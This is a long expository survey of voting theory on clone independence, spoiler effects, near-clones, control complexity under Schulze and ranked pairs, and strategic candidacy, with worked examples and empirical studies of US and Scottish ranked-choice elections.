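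This reasoning can fail when unrelated contests have equal margins. The original rule tries every order of the tied results and lets a candidate win if they win under any of them. Tideman proved independence only for elections without such ties, and conjectured that it always held. Zavist and Tideman disproved this with an example of nine voters and seven candidates, including two clones, b and b′. Ten of the contests have a margin of 3. When b′ is running, candidate a can win if the rule accepts b′'s wins over two rivals early and considers b's identical wins late. Without b′, candidate a loses under every order.

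Zavist and Tideman repaired the ranked pairs rule by using one voter's ranking to break ties. The repaired rule orders tied pairs by how high that voter ranks the candidate they prefer in each pair, and then by how high they rank the other. Since this voter ranks clones next to each other, the tie-breaker treats them alike, and the repaired rule is always independent of clones.

The repair gives one voter extra influence. To avoid this, Tideman suggested letting a candidate win if they would win with at least one of the voters as tie-breaker (reported in Holliday and Pacuit 2020, *Split Cycle*).

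### Schulze's method

Markus Schulze proposed another solution, the Schulze method, in 1997. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003. In an updated version of *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) counts more than 200 organisations with over four million members that use the method as of October 2026.

The method treats the head-to-head results as a network, with an arrow from the winner of each contest to the loser. A path from one candidate to another is as strong as the smallest margin along it. Candidate x wins if, for every rival y, the strongest path from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest path from y to x.

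In the example, a2 wins because its path to each other candidate is stronger than the path back. It beats b by 4, and b beats c by 6, so a2 has a path of strength 4 to both b and c. Its path to a1 has strength 6. The paths back to a2 all have strength 2, with b's going through c and a1's going through b and c.

Adding a clone never strengthens the best path between an outsider and another candidate. If a path runs through several clones, a shorter path through just one of them is at least as strong, because all the clones have the same margins against outsiders. Comparisons involving an outsider therefore stay the same. Paths between two clones can change, but comparisons between clones never form a cycle, so at least one clone is unbeaten by the others.

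### Which clone should win?

In the example, instant-runoff voting elects a1, although 9 of the 12 voters prefer a2 to a1. If a1 had not run, a2 would have won, so a2's supporters have a reason to want a1 off the ballot. This is compatible with independence of clones, which requires only that one of the two wins.

A stricter property, composition consistency, also determines which clone wins. Its definition groups the candidates into clone sets, where a candidate without clones forms a set alone, and elects winners in two stages. The first stage applies the voting rule to the sets, treating each as a single candidate. The second stage applies the same rule to the members of each winning set, ignoring everybody else. A rule is composition-consistent if it always elects exactly the candidates whom this two-stage procedure elects. In the example, the procedure with instant-runoff voting elects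 the pair of clones in the first stage and a2 in the second, by 9 to 3 over a1. On the full ballot, instant-runoff voting elects a1, so it isn't composition-consistent.

Berker and colleagues show that composition consistency is strictly stronger than independence of clones. They find that most of the well-known clone-independent rules, including Schulze's method, lack it. Ranked pairs has it if one voter's ranking breaks the ties.

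Schulze's method elects the right clone in the example above but not in the following one. Six voters rank a, b, c, five rank b, c, a, and five rank c, a, b. Two clones, a1 and a2, then replace a, and nine voters prefer a1 while seven prefer a2. Either clone beats b by 6, b beats c by 6, and c beats either clone by 4. Each clone therefore has a path of strength 4 to the other through b and c, which is stronger than a1's direct margin of 2 over a2. The two clones tie, but composition consistency requires a1 to win alone. Schulze claims composition consistency only for a version of the method with an added tie-breaking procedure.

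Berker and colleagues also show how to give the property to any neutral rule, meaning one that treats all candidates alike. A computer arranges the clone sets in a tree, with smaller sets branching off from larger ones. Starting at the top, it treats each branch as one candidate, applies the rule and moves to the winning branch, repeating these steps until it reaches individual candidates.

If every voter ranks three branches either x, y, z or z, y, x, there is no single way to group them, because x and y form a clone set and so do y and z. In this case the computer applies the rule to x and y alone. It moves to x if x wins, and to z, the other end of the order, if y wins.

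In the example with 12 voters, this modified version of plurality first gives the pair of clones 5 votes, b 4 votes and c 3 votes. It then elects a2 over a1 by 9 to 3.

Tideman had already objected in 1987 to rules that begin by searching for clones, because the result can change abruptly when a group of candidates just fails to be a clone set. Suppose one of the three voters in the first row ranks a1, b, a2, c instead. No non-trivial clone set remains, so the modified rule elects b, as ordinary plurality does. Instant-runoff voting still elects a1. This is a serious weakness of the modified rule, since real voters rarely agree exactly on which candidates belong together.

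### Copies that everyone ranks lower

Plurality is not independent of clones, but it satisfies a narrower condition called *p-Clone Invariance*. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, adds a copy x′ next to candidate x on every ballot. In each group of voters who rank the original candidates the same way, the same fixed share p ranks x above the copy. The condition requires the set of winners to stay exactly the same, so the copy can't win.

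When p = 1, every voter ranks the copy just below the original, so the copy gets no first places and no plurality score changes. Vote splitting requires some of x's supporters to prefer the copy. In the earlier race, which a won by 5 to 4 before the copy was added, three of a's supporters stayed with a and two chose the copy, so p was 0.6 among them and b won.

Goto proves that plurality is the only consistent rule that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and satisfies the condition for p = 1. "Consistent" has the same meaning here as in the theorem about approval voting.

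A 1975 theorem of H. P. Young shows that only scoring rules, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties, satisfy the other three conditions. A two-voter election shows why only first places can count. One voter ranks x above y and the other ranks y above x, so x and y tie. When a clone x′ enters just below x, the rankings become x, x′, y and y, x, x′. Candidate x has a first and a second place, while y has a first and a third, so they still tie only if second place is worth the same as third. Goto extends this argument to any number of candidates. Borda fails because second place earns one point more than third, which causes teaming.

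Instant-runoff voting is also unaffected by a copy whom everyone ranks below the original, but it isn't consistent, so the theorem excludes it. The theorem therefore relies heavily on consistency to single out plurality.

Goto also studies a weaker condition, under which the copy may win as long as the original winners still win and no other original candidate joins them. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, and with four or more candidates, the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition ties all candidates in every election. A chair who wants to split a rival's vote under plurality would look for a copy that some of the rival's supporters prefer, so the theorem about p = 1 doesn't rule out this kind of control.

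### Spoilers who are not clones

Independence of clones doesn't cover a new candidate who isn't a clone of an existing one. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant-runoff voting. Their version has 100 voters and three candidates, a Republican r, a Democrat d and a Progressive p.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
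| 37 | r, d, p |
| 29 | d, p, r |
| 34 | p, d, r |

Without r, d beats p by 66 to 34. With r on the ballot, d has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and p beats r by 63 to 37. Adding r therefore changes the winner from d to p, even though d would also beat r head to head.

Holliday and Pacuit propose a property called *immunity to spoilers*. It requires that if a would win without b, and more voters prefer a to b than b to a, then a must still win when b enters, unless b wins. Instant-runoff voting violates this in the Burlington example, where r is the newcomer.

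Composition consistency would also require d to win in this example, because d and p happen to be clones and a majority prefers d. But if one of the 29 voters ranks d, r, p instead, d and p are no longer clones and composition consistency no longer applies. Instant-runoff voting still elects p, and immunity to spoilers still requires d to win.

Immunity to spoilers doesn't protect a candidate from every losing newcomer. In the example with 12 voters, c would win if b left, but b beats c by 9 to 3, so the property allows b's presence to make c lose. Holliday and Pacuit argue that a rule should allow such effects, because the majority preference for the newcomer over the previous winner is relevant to who should win.

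Ranked pairs and Schulze's method are not immune to spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit give an election in which ranked pairs accepts a's win over b, then b's over c, then c's over d, and elects a. When e enters, c beats e and e beats b, both by larger margins than b's over c, so the rule discards b's win over c. It then accepts d's win over a, which it had previously discarded. This puts c above d and d above a, so c wins. Candidate a therefore loses because e entered, even though a majority prefers a to e.

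They offer Split Cycle as a rule with both properties. In every majority cycle, it marks the win or wins with the smallest margin. It then discards all the marked wins and elects every candidate who has no remaining loss. In the example with 12 voters, it discards only c's wins over a1 and a2, which leaves a2 as the only unbeaten candidate. Adding b can't hurt a candidate who beats b, because that candidate gains no new loss, and any new cycles can only cause more wins to be discarded.

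### What these rules give up

Instant-runoff voting is not monotonic, which means that a candidate can lose by rising in some voters' rankings while everything else stays the same. For example, B beats A by 13 to 8 in the instant-runoff election among the 21 voters from the first section. If the three voters who rank A, B, C, D move B up to first place, B has 10 first places, C has 6 and A has 5. D still drops out first, but A drops out next instead of C. All five of A's votes then pass to C, who beats B by 11 to 10.

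Under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, extra voters who rank a candidate last can cause that candidate to win. Under the last two methods, extra voters who rank a candidate first can also cause that candidate to lose. Split Cycle avoids both problems but sometimes selects more than one winner. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations with very large electorates, it selected an average of 1.03 winners with five candidates and 1.42 with 20.

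The next table follows their comparison. "One vote breaks ties" means that, for any tied winner, some single extra ballot would make that candidate the sole winner.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Immune to spoilers | Elects Condorcet winners | Monotonic | One vote breaks ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes, with a suitable tie-breaker | no | yes | yes | yes |
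| Schulze | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Maximin | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copeland | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Plurality | no | no | no | yes | yes |

### Other ways to control the candidate list

A chair can still control elections under clone-independent rules by adding or deleting candidates who aren't clones. In the example with 12 voters, a chair who wants c to win only has to delete b. Then c beats both a1 and a2 by 7 to 5 and wins under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle.

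*Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) lists how hard it is to find such changes. For ranked pairs, it assumes a fixed way of breaking ties.

| The chair's action | Schulze | Ranked pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding, to elect | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding, to block | open | NP-complete |
| Deleting, to elect | NP-complete | NP-complete |
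| Deleting, to block | easy | NP-complete |

Under Schulze's method, a spoiler can help the chair's favourite by completing a path. Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, use this to translate 3-SAT into an election. Each condition in the 3-SAT problem becomes a candidate who beats the favourite, p, by 2 votes. Each variable has two spoilers, one for "true" and one for "false". A spoiler has a 4-vote win over the candidate for each condition that its value satisfies, and p has a path of strength 4 to every spoiler. Adding a spoiler therefore gives p a path of strength 4 to those candidates.

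For each variable, p also loses to another candidate if the chair adds neither spoiler, and to a different one if the chair adds both. So the chair has to add exactly one spoiler, which sets the variable's value. Candidate p wins only if the chosen values satisfy every condition.

Menton and Singh also published a proof for deleting candidates to elect someone, but Maushagen and colleagues found that the proof turned one solvable puzzle into an election the chair couldn't control, and they repaired it by changing the votes.

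Deleting candidates to block someone is easy because the chair can consider one rival at a time. To stop x, the chair needs a rival y whose path to x is stronger than x's path to y, and can get this by deleting candidates on x's strong paths to y. Finding the fewest points to remove from a network to cut all paths between two others is a standard problem with a fast solution, which Maushagen and colleagues adapt. Their method works under the co-winner convention, but the complexity under the unique-winner convention is still open.

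## What happens when candidates are similar but not exact clones?

Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method protect against exact clones, but among thousands of voters, someone nearly always ranks a third candidate between two similar ones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Théo Delemazure examines how much of that protection remains when two candidates are only nearly clones.

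### Measuring similarity

Delemazure uses two measures of how far a pair of candidates is from being clones. Alpha is the share of voters who rank another candidate between the two. Beta is the average number of candidates ranked between them, which is also the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to make the pair adjacent. Both are 0 for exact clones. With three candidates, alpha and beta are always equal, since at most one candidate can be ranked between the other two.

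An example with ten voters and 100 candidates, a1 to a100, separates them:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | a2, a1, a3, then everyone else |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3, then everyone else |
| 1 | a1, a3, a100, then everyone else, with a2 last |

| Pair | Alpha | Beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a1 and a2 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| a1 and a3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only the last voter separates a1 from a2, but that voter ranks 98 candidates between them. Four voters separate a1 from a3, each with only a2 in between. The closer pair is a1 and a2 by alpha, but a1 and a3 by beta. Under beta, one eccentric ballot can outweigh the other nine, while alpha doesn't reflect how far apart a voter ranks two candidates.

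The average over all pairs of candidates is always (m − 2)/m for alpha and (m − 2)/3 for beta, where m is the number of candidates. With eight candidates, the average alpha is 0.75, so at least one pair has an alpha of 0.75 or less even if the voters rank at random.

### Finding groups of near-clones

For groups of three or more similar candidates, the first task is to find them. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, study how hard this is under several definitions. Under one definition, at least w voters must rank the group's members consecutively. Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) explored this idea earlier in *Discovering Consistent Subelections*. For a pair, this is the same as a limit on alpha. Such groups are easy to find because each must form an unbroken run on at least one ballot. A ballot with ten candidates has only 55 runs,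 and a computer can count how many other voters keep each run together.

Under another definition, every voter must rank the group's members close together, with at most q outsiders in between. Deciding whether a group of a given size exists is then NP-complete. Two candidates can't both belong if even one voter ranks them far apart, so the task resembles choosing a group that contains no conflicting pairs.

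Groups of near-clones are easier to find when q, the maximum number of outsiders a voter may rank between group members, is small. An algorithm takes one ballot, tries each possible pair of highest and lowest members, and starts with that pair and everyone between them. If another voter ranks more than q other candidates between members of this set, that voter's highest or lowest candidate in the set must be an outsider, so the algorithm tries removing each. It never needs more than q removals, so each starting pair leads to at most 2^q branches, or 8 when q is 3.

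As with approval ballots, dividing all the candidates into a given number of such groups is hard in general. The problem is easy for pairs but NP-complete once groups may have three members. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend general-purpose solvers for practical cases.

### Why no rule can ignore every near-clone

Suppose a voting rule extended independence of clones to every pair with a small enough alpha, so that whichever of the two left the ballot, the other would inherit any victory. Delemazure proves that this is impossible, for any alpha above zero, if the rule follows the majority in two-candidate races. The proof uses elections like this one:

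| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 | a, b, c |
| 5,000 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

All the voters rank b and c together, and all but one rank a and b together. Head to head, a beats both b and c, and c beats b, each time by 5,001 to 5,000. Every possible winner leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, b must win once a leaves, but c beats b.
- If b wins, c must win once b leaves, but a beats c.
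- If c wins, b must win once c leaves, but a beats b.

Adding equal numbers of voters to the two large groups makes alpha as small as you like, so no threshold works.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Every contest in the example is decided by a single vote. All three clone-independent rules elect a, and the condition then requires b to win when a leaves. Delemazure concedes that this requirement may be too strong, because the voters who don't rank a pair next to each other may put one first and the other last.

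### A weaker condition

Delemazure therefore tries a weaker condition, which requires only that one of the two can leave without affecting the outsiders or whether the pair wins. In the example, b can leave and a still wins. The condition rules out mutual spoilers, two similar candidates who would each have won without the other, but it allows one similar candidate to spoil the election for the other.

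With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method fail even this condition for every alpha above zero. Here is the instant-runoff example with 405 voters, of whom only four, about 1%, separate a and b:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

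Near-clones a and b start with 102 votes each, c with 101 and d with 100. After d and then c are eliminated, a beats b by 303 to 102. If either a or b had not run, two voters would have moved to d, putting d ahead of c with 102 votes. Then c's 101 votes would have gone to d, who would have beaten the remaining near-clone by 203 to 202.

The counterexample for ranked pairs and Schulze's method uses a cycle. Candidate c beats a, but b beats c by more, and a beats b by more still, so a's loss to c doesn't count against a. If b is removed, that loss counts and c wins. If a is removed, the winner is a fourth candidate who narrowly beats b.

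With three candidates the results are better. Instant-runoff voting satisfies the weaker condition whenever alpha is at most one third and the election has a single winner. An election with 100 voters and an alpha of 0.38 shows what can happen above the threshold:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | c, a, b |
| 19 | a, c, b |
| 19 | b, c, a |
| 15 | a, b, c |
| 15 | b, a, c |

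Candidate c is eliminated first, with 32 votes against 34 each for a and b, and a wins. If a or b withdraws before the election, c wins 51 to 49.

Below the threshold this can't happen. If a or b is eliminated first, the result would have been the same without that candidate, so the only case left to check is the one where c is eliminated first. In that case c has at most a third of the first places. At most another third of the voters put c between a and b, and one of the pair, say a, is the first choice of at least half of those voters. If b is removed, c gains only the ballots that rank b first, c second and a third, which are at most a sixth of the total. So c has at most half the votes, and because the election must have a single winner, an exact tie is excluded and c loses to a.

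Scoring rules, too, are easier to handle with three candidates than with four, where Goto's negative result begins. Suppose a copy of one candidate enters a two-candidate plurality race, and the same share p of each candidate's supporters, at least half, prefers the original to the copy. Giving 1 point for first place, 1 − p for second and 0 for third in the three-way race keeps the winner of the two-candidate race in first place, although officials would have to know p before the vote.

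Ranked pairs and Schulze's method satisfy the weaker condition for every alpha when there are three candidates and a single winner. They also satisfy it with any number of candidates if there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one member of any pair is not that winner and can be removed without changing the result. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. This protection does not depend on similarity, so passing the weaker test is weak evidence of how a rule treats near-clones.

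### Near-clones in real ballots

Delemazure looked for near-clones in three sets of real rankings. The third comes from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements about a political topic.

| | Scottish council elections | Figure-skating contests | Group deliberations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 1,070 | 48 | 2,581 |
| Voters in each | 43 to 2,905 | 7 to 9 judges | 5 |
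| Candidates in each | 3 to 14 | 14 to 30 | 4 |
| Share with exact clones | 0% | 46% | 36.5% |

With so few voters, exact clones often arise by chance. When five people rank four candidates at random, exact clones appear 17.3% of the time, about half the rate in the deliberations. The Scottish elections had far more voters, and none contained a pair of exact clones, although parties often ran several candidates.

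Near-clones were common in Scotland. On average, the closest pair in each election had an alpha of 0.24 and a beta of 0.44. Of the pairs with an alpha of 0.2 or less, 99.4% belonged to the same party. Among pairs from different parties, the smallest alpha averaged 0.45.

The next table shows how often removals left the Scottish results unchanged. The first two columns cover pairs with an alpha of at most 0.2, and the last covers whole elections.

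| Rule | Either of the pair can leave | At least one of the pair can leave | Any one losing candidate can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Borda | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Plurality | 84% | 87% | 68% |

These must be the shares of cases that satisfy the conditions, although the paper's caption says "break". In the same table, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs score 1 for exact clones, which don't affect the result under either rule.

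The clone-independent rules did better with near-clones than Borda and plurality, despite the impossibility theorem. The 94% probably understates how well they protect against spoilers, because a pair also fails the strict test if the winner leaves and a party colleague doesn't win instead. Independence of clones may not fully explain their advantage, since ranked pairs also elects Condorcet winners.

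The figures have two limitations. Delemazure kept only ballots that ranked every candidate, and voters who do that may differ from the rest. Delemazure also counted the ballots as if they were for one seat, although the voters were filling several. In a real contest for one seat, most parties would nominate only one person, so there would be fewer close pairs.

### Spoilers in American elections

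In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) looked for spoilers in 182 instant-runoff elections where nobody had a majority of first-place votes, since a candidate with a majority would win whichever losers were removed. They found three elections (1.6%) where removing one or more losers would have changed the winner. An earlier study had found two such elections in 170. They may have missed some because they could not test every combination of losers in races with many candidates.

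One of the three was the Burlington race that Holliday and Pacuit simplified, and another was a 2021 council race in Minneapolis with a majority cycle. The third was Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, in which two near-clones, the Republicans Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, faced a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Begich was eliminated first, with 53,810 votes to Palin's 58,974 and Peltola's 75,799. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin and 15,478 to Peltola, while 11,262 named nobody else. Peltola won by 91,277 to 86,044. Without Palin in the race, the same ballots would have elected Begich by about 87,900 to 79,400.

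About 10% of all ballots put Peltola between the two Republicans. Even if everyone who named only Begich or only Palin had preferred Peltola to the other Republican, alpha would have been 0.27, still below one third. The weaker condition therefore holds, and Peltola would have won even if Begich had left. But Palin was still a spoiler. If 2,617 of the 15,478 Begich voters who ranked Peltola second had chosen Palin instead, Palin would have won. So a modest share of voters who don't see two candidates as interchangeable can undo the protection.

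Spoilers appear to be more common under Borda than under instant-runoff voting. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted American ranked-choice elections under five versions of Borda. Among the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates, between 3.3% and 9.6% had spoilers, depending on the version. The sample includes races in which a candidate had an outright majority, so the comparison, if anything, favors Borda.

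One of these recounts contains a clear case of teaming. In a 2022 race for the Alaska state House, the Republican Sarah Vance received 4,960 of 9,519 first-place votes. Under two of the Borda versions, the independent Louis Flora would have won, partly because 2,118 of Flora's supporters ranked another independent, Ginger Bryant, second and Vance last. Only 423 voters ranked Vance between the two independents. Vance would have won under both versions if Bryant had not run.

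A team of mathematicians reports a larger comparison in the Milwaukee Independent, covering about 2,000 elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland and 60 million simulated ones. Plurality produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as instant-runoff voting. All these comparisons reuse ballots from one rule to judge another, and voters and parties might have behaved differently under the other rule.

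### Elections for several seats

A losing candidate can change the result in more ways when an election fills several seats. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026) removed each losing candidate in turn from 999 Scottish elections. Under Scotland's version of the single transferable vote, 49 elections had a spoiler, meaning a loser whose removal changed who won. Spoilers affected 49 of the 3,473 seats (1.4%).

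A 2022 election in Edinburgh shows how this can happen without vote splitting. With everyone running, the Scottish National Party's Nicolson had 2,683.4 votes in the sixth round, just short of the quota of 2,684. In the next round Nicolson rose to 2,936.8, and most of the large surplus went to the Green candidate, Bandel, who beat the Liberal Democrat, Wood, to the last seat. If the Conservative candidate, Herring, had not run, Nicolson would have met a slightly lower quota earlier with a surplus of about one vote, and Wood would have beaten Bandel.

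Brubach and colleagues also checked whether the spoiler's first-choice supporters preferred the candidate who gained the seat or the one who lost it. In the Scottish system, they preferred the one who lost it in 61% of the 66 cases, as vote splitting would predict. In the other 39%, they preferred the one who gained it, so they were better off with the spoiler in the race. When each voter has a single vote and the top candidates take the seats, 97% of cases fit vote splitting.

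They then added artificial clones to the same ballots. In the table below, the middle column counts elections in which cloning a loser gets the original elected, but not the clone, when every voter ranks the clone just below the original. The last column counts elections in which cloning a winner makes both lose when half the voters prefer the clone to the original. Meek's method is a version of the single transferable vote that lowers the quota as ballots run out of ranked candidates.

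| Rule | Elections with a spoiler | Copying a loser helps | Copying a winner hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scottish single transferable vote | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Meek's method | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vote | 105 | 0 | 793 |
| Bloc voting | 66 | 302 | 89 |
| k-Borda, no points for unranked candidates | 44 | 223 | 104 |
| k-Borda, unranked candidates share the next place | 165 | 770 | 0 |

Under the single vote, even a copy that only 10% of voters prefer would defeat a winner in 139 elections. Under the Scottish system, a copy of a winner often takes a seat of its own, in 191 elections if every voter ranks it below the original and in 259 if half prefer it. Some parties had enough votes for another seat but too few candidates to fill it. Copying a winner changes which other candidates win in only 12 to 36 elections, depending on how many voters prefer the copy.

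Exact copies are the easiest case for the single transferable vote, however, and most spoilers in the real ballots were of another kind. The spoiler and the candidate who lost the seat were each the favourite alternative of the other's supporters in only one of the 49 elections. Protection against clones therefore did little to prevent the spoilers that occurred in Scotland, although it would have thwarted a party that tried to win by nominating copies.

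## What if candidates and parties decide for themselves who runs?

In most elections no chair chooses the candidates. Candidates decide for themselves whether to stand, and they usually care who wins if they don't. In the election with 21 voters, A wins under plurality, but B wins if C withdraws. If C has the same preferences as the six voters who rank C first, B second and A last, C gets a better result by staying out, despite being the Condorcet winner.

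*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) began the general study of such decisions, known as strategic candidacy. In its model, each potential candidate ranks all the candidates, putting themselves first, and decides before the vote whether to run. A voting rule is *candidate-stable* if, when everybody runs, no candidate can get a result they prefer by withdrawing alone. Plurality fails this test because of C.

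### Why nearly every rule fails

Dutta and colleagues proved that a candidate-stable rule must be a dictatorship if it is unanimous, meaning that a candidate whom every voter ranks first among those running always wins. Under a dictatorship in their sense, one particular voter's favourite wins whenever all the potential candidates run or only one stays out. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are at least three potential candidates and at least two voters, and no candidate votes.
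- Voters may rank the candidates in any order. Candidates put themselves first but may rank the others in any order.
- The rule always elects one person, and the result depends only on how the voters rank those who are running.

Under rules that follow the majority in two-way races, a majority cycle can give a candidate a reason to withdraw. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and a wins the three-way race. If b withdraws, c beats a and wins, so b will withdraw if b prefers c to a. The same argument works if b or c wins the three-way race.

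*Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a short proof for all other rules. Under a stable rule, a loser's withdrawal can never change the winner. If it changed the winner from x to y, a loser who preferred y to x would withdraw, and the rule can't prevent this because it ignores candidates' preferences. Together with unanimity, this means that a candidate can't win if every voter prefers the same rival on the ballot. The rule then satisfies the conditions of a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that only dictatorships meet a few reasonable-looking requirements on a voting rule.

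The impossibility can also be proved by considering insincere voting. According to *Strategic candidacy, monotonicity, and strategy-proofness* (2005), no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences under a rule that is unanimous and candidate-stable. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must be a dictatorship if at least three candidates can win. Eraslan and McLennan found in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* that the impossibility remains when ties and indifferent voters are allowed.

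The result can change if candidates vote. In an earlier draft of their paper, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) describe a stable rule for four voters, three of whom are the candidates. If all three candidates run, the other voter decides the order in which they face each other, and the candidates vote. If only two run, the other voter picks the winner. This exception has little practical value, and Ehlers and Weymark note that, when candidates vote, stability still conflicts with a weak form of unanimity combined with a monotonicity condition that many common rules satisfy.

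The theorem shows that each rule has at least one election in which a candidate has a reason to withdraw, but not how often such elections occur. Rules that elect Condorcet winners avoid the problem whenever a Condorcet winner exists, as in nearly all the American ranked-choice elections mentioned earlier. Under plurality, a candidate can have a reason to withdraw even when a Condorcet winner exists.

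When candidates withdraw, others may want to withdraw or return in response. Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*, ask whether there is always a line-up that no single candidate wants to change by joining or leaving, and that produces the same winner as the full field. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, plurality with runoff and most scoring rules don't guarantee one. Copeland's rule does for any number of candidates, if the number of voters is odd.

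One such line-up consists of the Copeland winner x from the full field and everyone x beats. If any of the others withdraws, x still wins because it beats everyone left. If another candidate joins, x at least ties for first, because it keeps all its wins from the full field, where nobody had more. Any tie goes to x as long as officials use the same fixed tie-breaking order as in the full field. But if several candidates can act together, almost no rule guarantees a stable line-up, and Copeland's rule doesn't either.

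### Candidates who care about their clones

Dutta and colleagues let candidates rank their rivals in any order. Berker and colleagues instead assume that candidates want the winner to be as similar to themselves as possible. They define the distance between two candidates as one less than the size of the smallest clone set containing both.

In the 12-voter example from the section on exact clones, a1 and a2 are at distance 1 from each other and distance 3 from b and c. Under plurality, a2 should therefore withdraw, because a1 then wins instead of b.

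In this model, running is a dominant strategy under any rule that is independent of clones, so it is never worse than withdrawing, whatever the other candidates do. Suppose w would win without you, and let K be the smallest clone set that contains you and w. If you enter, a member of K still wins, and no member of K is further from you than w is.

This avoids the earlier theorem by limiting what candidates want, while voters can still rank the candidates in any order. But the limit is severe, because in an election with no exact clones, like the Scottish council elections that Delemazure studied, all candidates are equally far apart and the model treats each one as indifferent about which rival wins. It therefore leaves out Sarah Palin's good reason to withdraw in Alaska if she preferred her fellow Republican to the Democrat. Berker and colleagues also concede that two extremists from opposite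 ends of the spectrum would count as clones if every voter ranked them in the last two places.

### When running is obviously right

A dominant strategy only helps candidates who recognise it. In the example with 12 voters, a1 should run under instant-runoff voting, because running is at least as good as withdrawing for each fixed choice by the others. But a1 might withdraw after reasoning that c could win if a1 runs and b drops out, while a2 wins if a1 withdraws and everyone else runs, which a1 prefers. This reasoning is mistaken because it compares two situations in which b behaves differently.

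The economist Shengwu Li introduced a stricter standard in 2017 to address such mistakes. A choice is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, judged when you have to choose. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if everyone's recommended choice is obviously dominant. Participants then don't need to work through what others might do.

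Berker and colleagues achieve this with composition consistency, the requirement that the rule elect the best member of the best clone set. Voters rank all the candidates, and officials first count each clone set as a single candidate. Officials then ask only the members of the winning set whether they want to run. In the example, the pair of clones wins the first count under instant-runoff voting, so officials ask a1 and a2. The worst result a1 can get by running is that a2 wins, which is also the best result it can get by withdrawing. So a1 has nothing to lose by running.

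The organiser can also promise each candidate that if they agree to run, the winner will come from their own clone set. Candidates can check this promise against the result. But the procedure is unusual because people appear on the ballot before they decide whether to run, and it assumes that at least one member of every clone set is willing to run.

Berker and colleagues suggest that major American parties may still hold primaries before the few elections that use instant-runoff voting partly because the method's independence of clones isn't obvious. In theory, a party could let all its willing candidates run without reducing its chances. But candidates may not believe this, or may fear that voters will blame them for a defeat. The parties may also care which of their candidates wins, and independence of clones doesn't determine that.

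They haven't tested this explanation, and they mention another, that a party may want to spend a limited campaign budget on one person. The Alaskan election also shows that a party can have good reason to fear running two similar candidates, since real candidates are rarely exact clones.

### Parties that choose a nominee

In many elections each party nominates exactly one person, so it must decide whom to run. Suppose that in the election with 21 voters, B and C belong to the same party, and A and D each belong to a party of their own. Under plurality, if the party nominates B, B beats A by 13 votes to 8. If it nominates C, seven of B's voters choose D instead, and A wins with 8 votes against 7 for D and 6 for C. Yet 11 of the 21 voters prefer C to B, so a primary open to all of them would nominate C, and the party would lose.

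Parties sometimes replace a nominee for strategic reasons. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, cite the Democrats replacing Joe Biden with Kamala Harris in 2024 and Poland's Civic Platform replacing Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska with Rafał Trzaskowski in 2020, though both substitutes lost.

They credit Faliszewski and colleagues with a formal model in which all the voters' rankings are known. In the *Possible President* problem, the task is to decide whether a given party wins under at least one choice of nominees by all the parties. In the *Necessary President* problem, the task is to decide whether a given nominee wins no matter whom the other parties nominate. With the parties above, A is a possible president under plurality but not a necessary one.

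Necessary President and Possible President are both hard in general under plurality. If preferences are single-peaked, Necessary President becomes easy, but Possible President stays NP-complete unless each party's potential nominees are next to one another in the left-to-right order of candidates.

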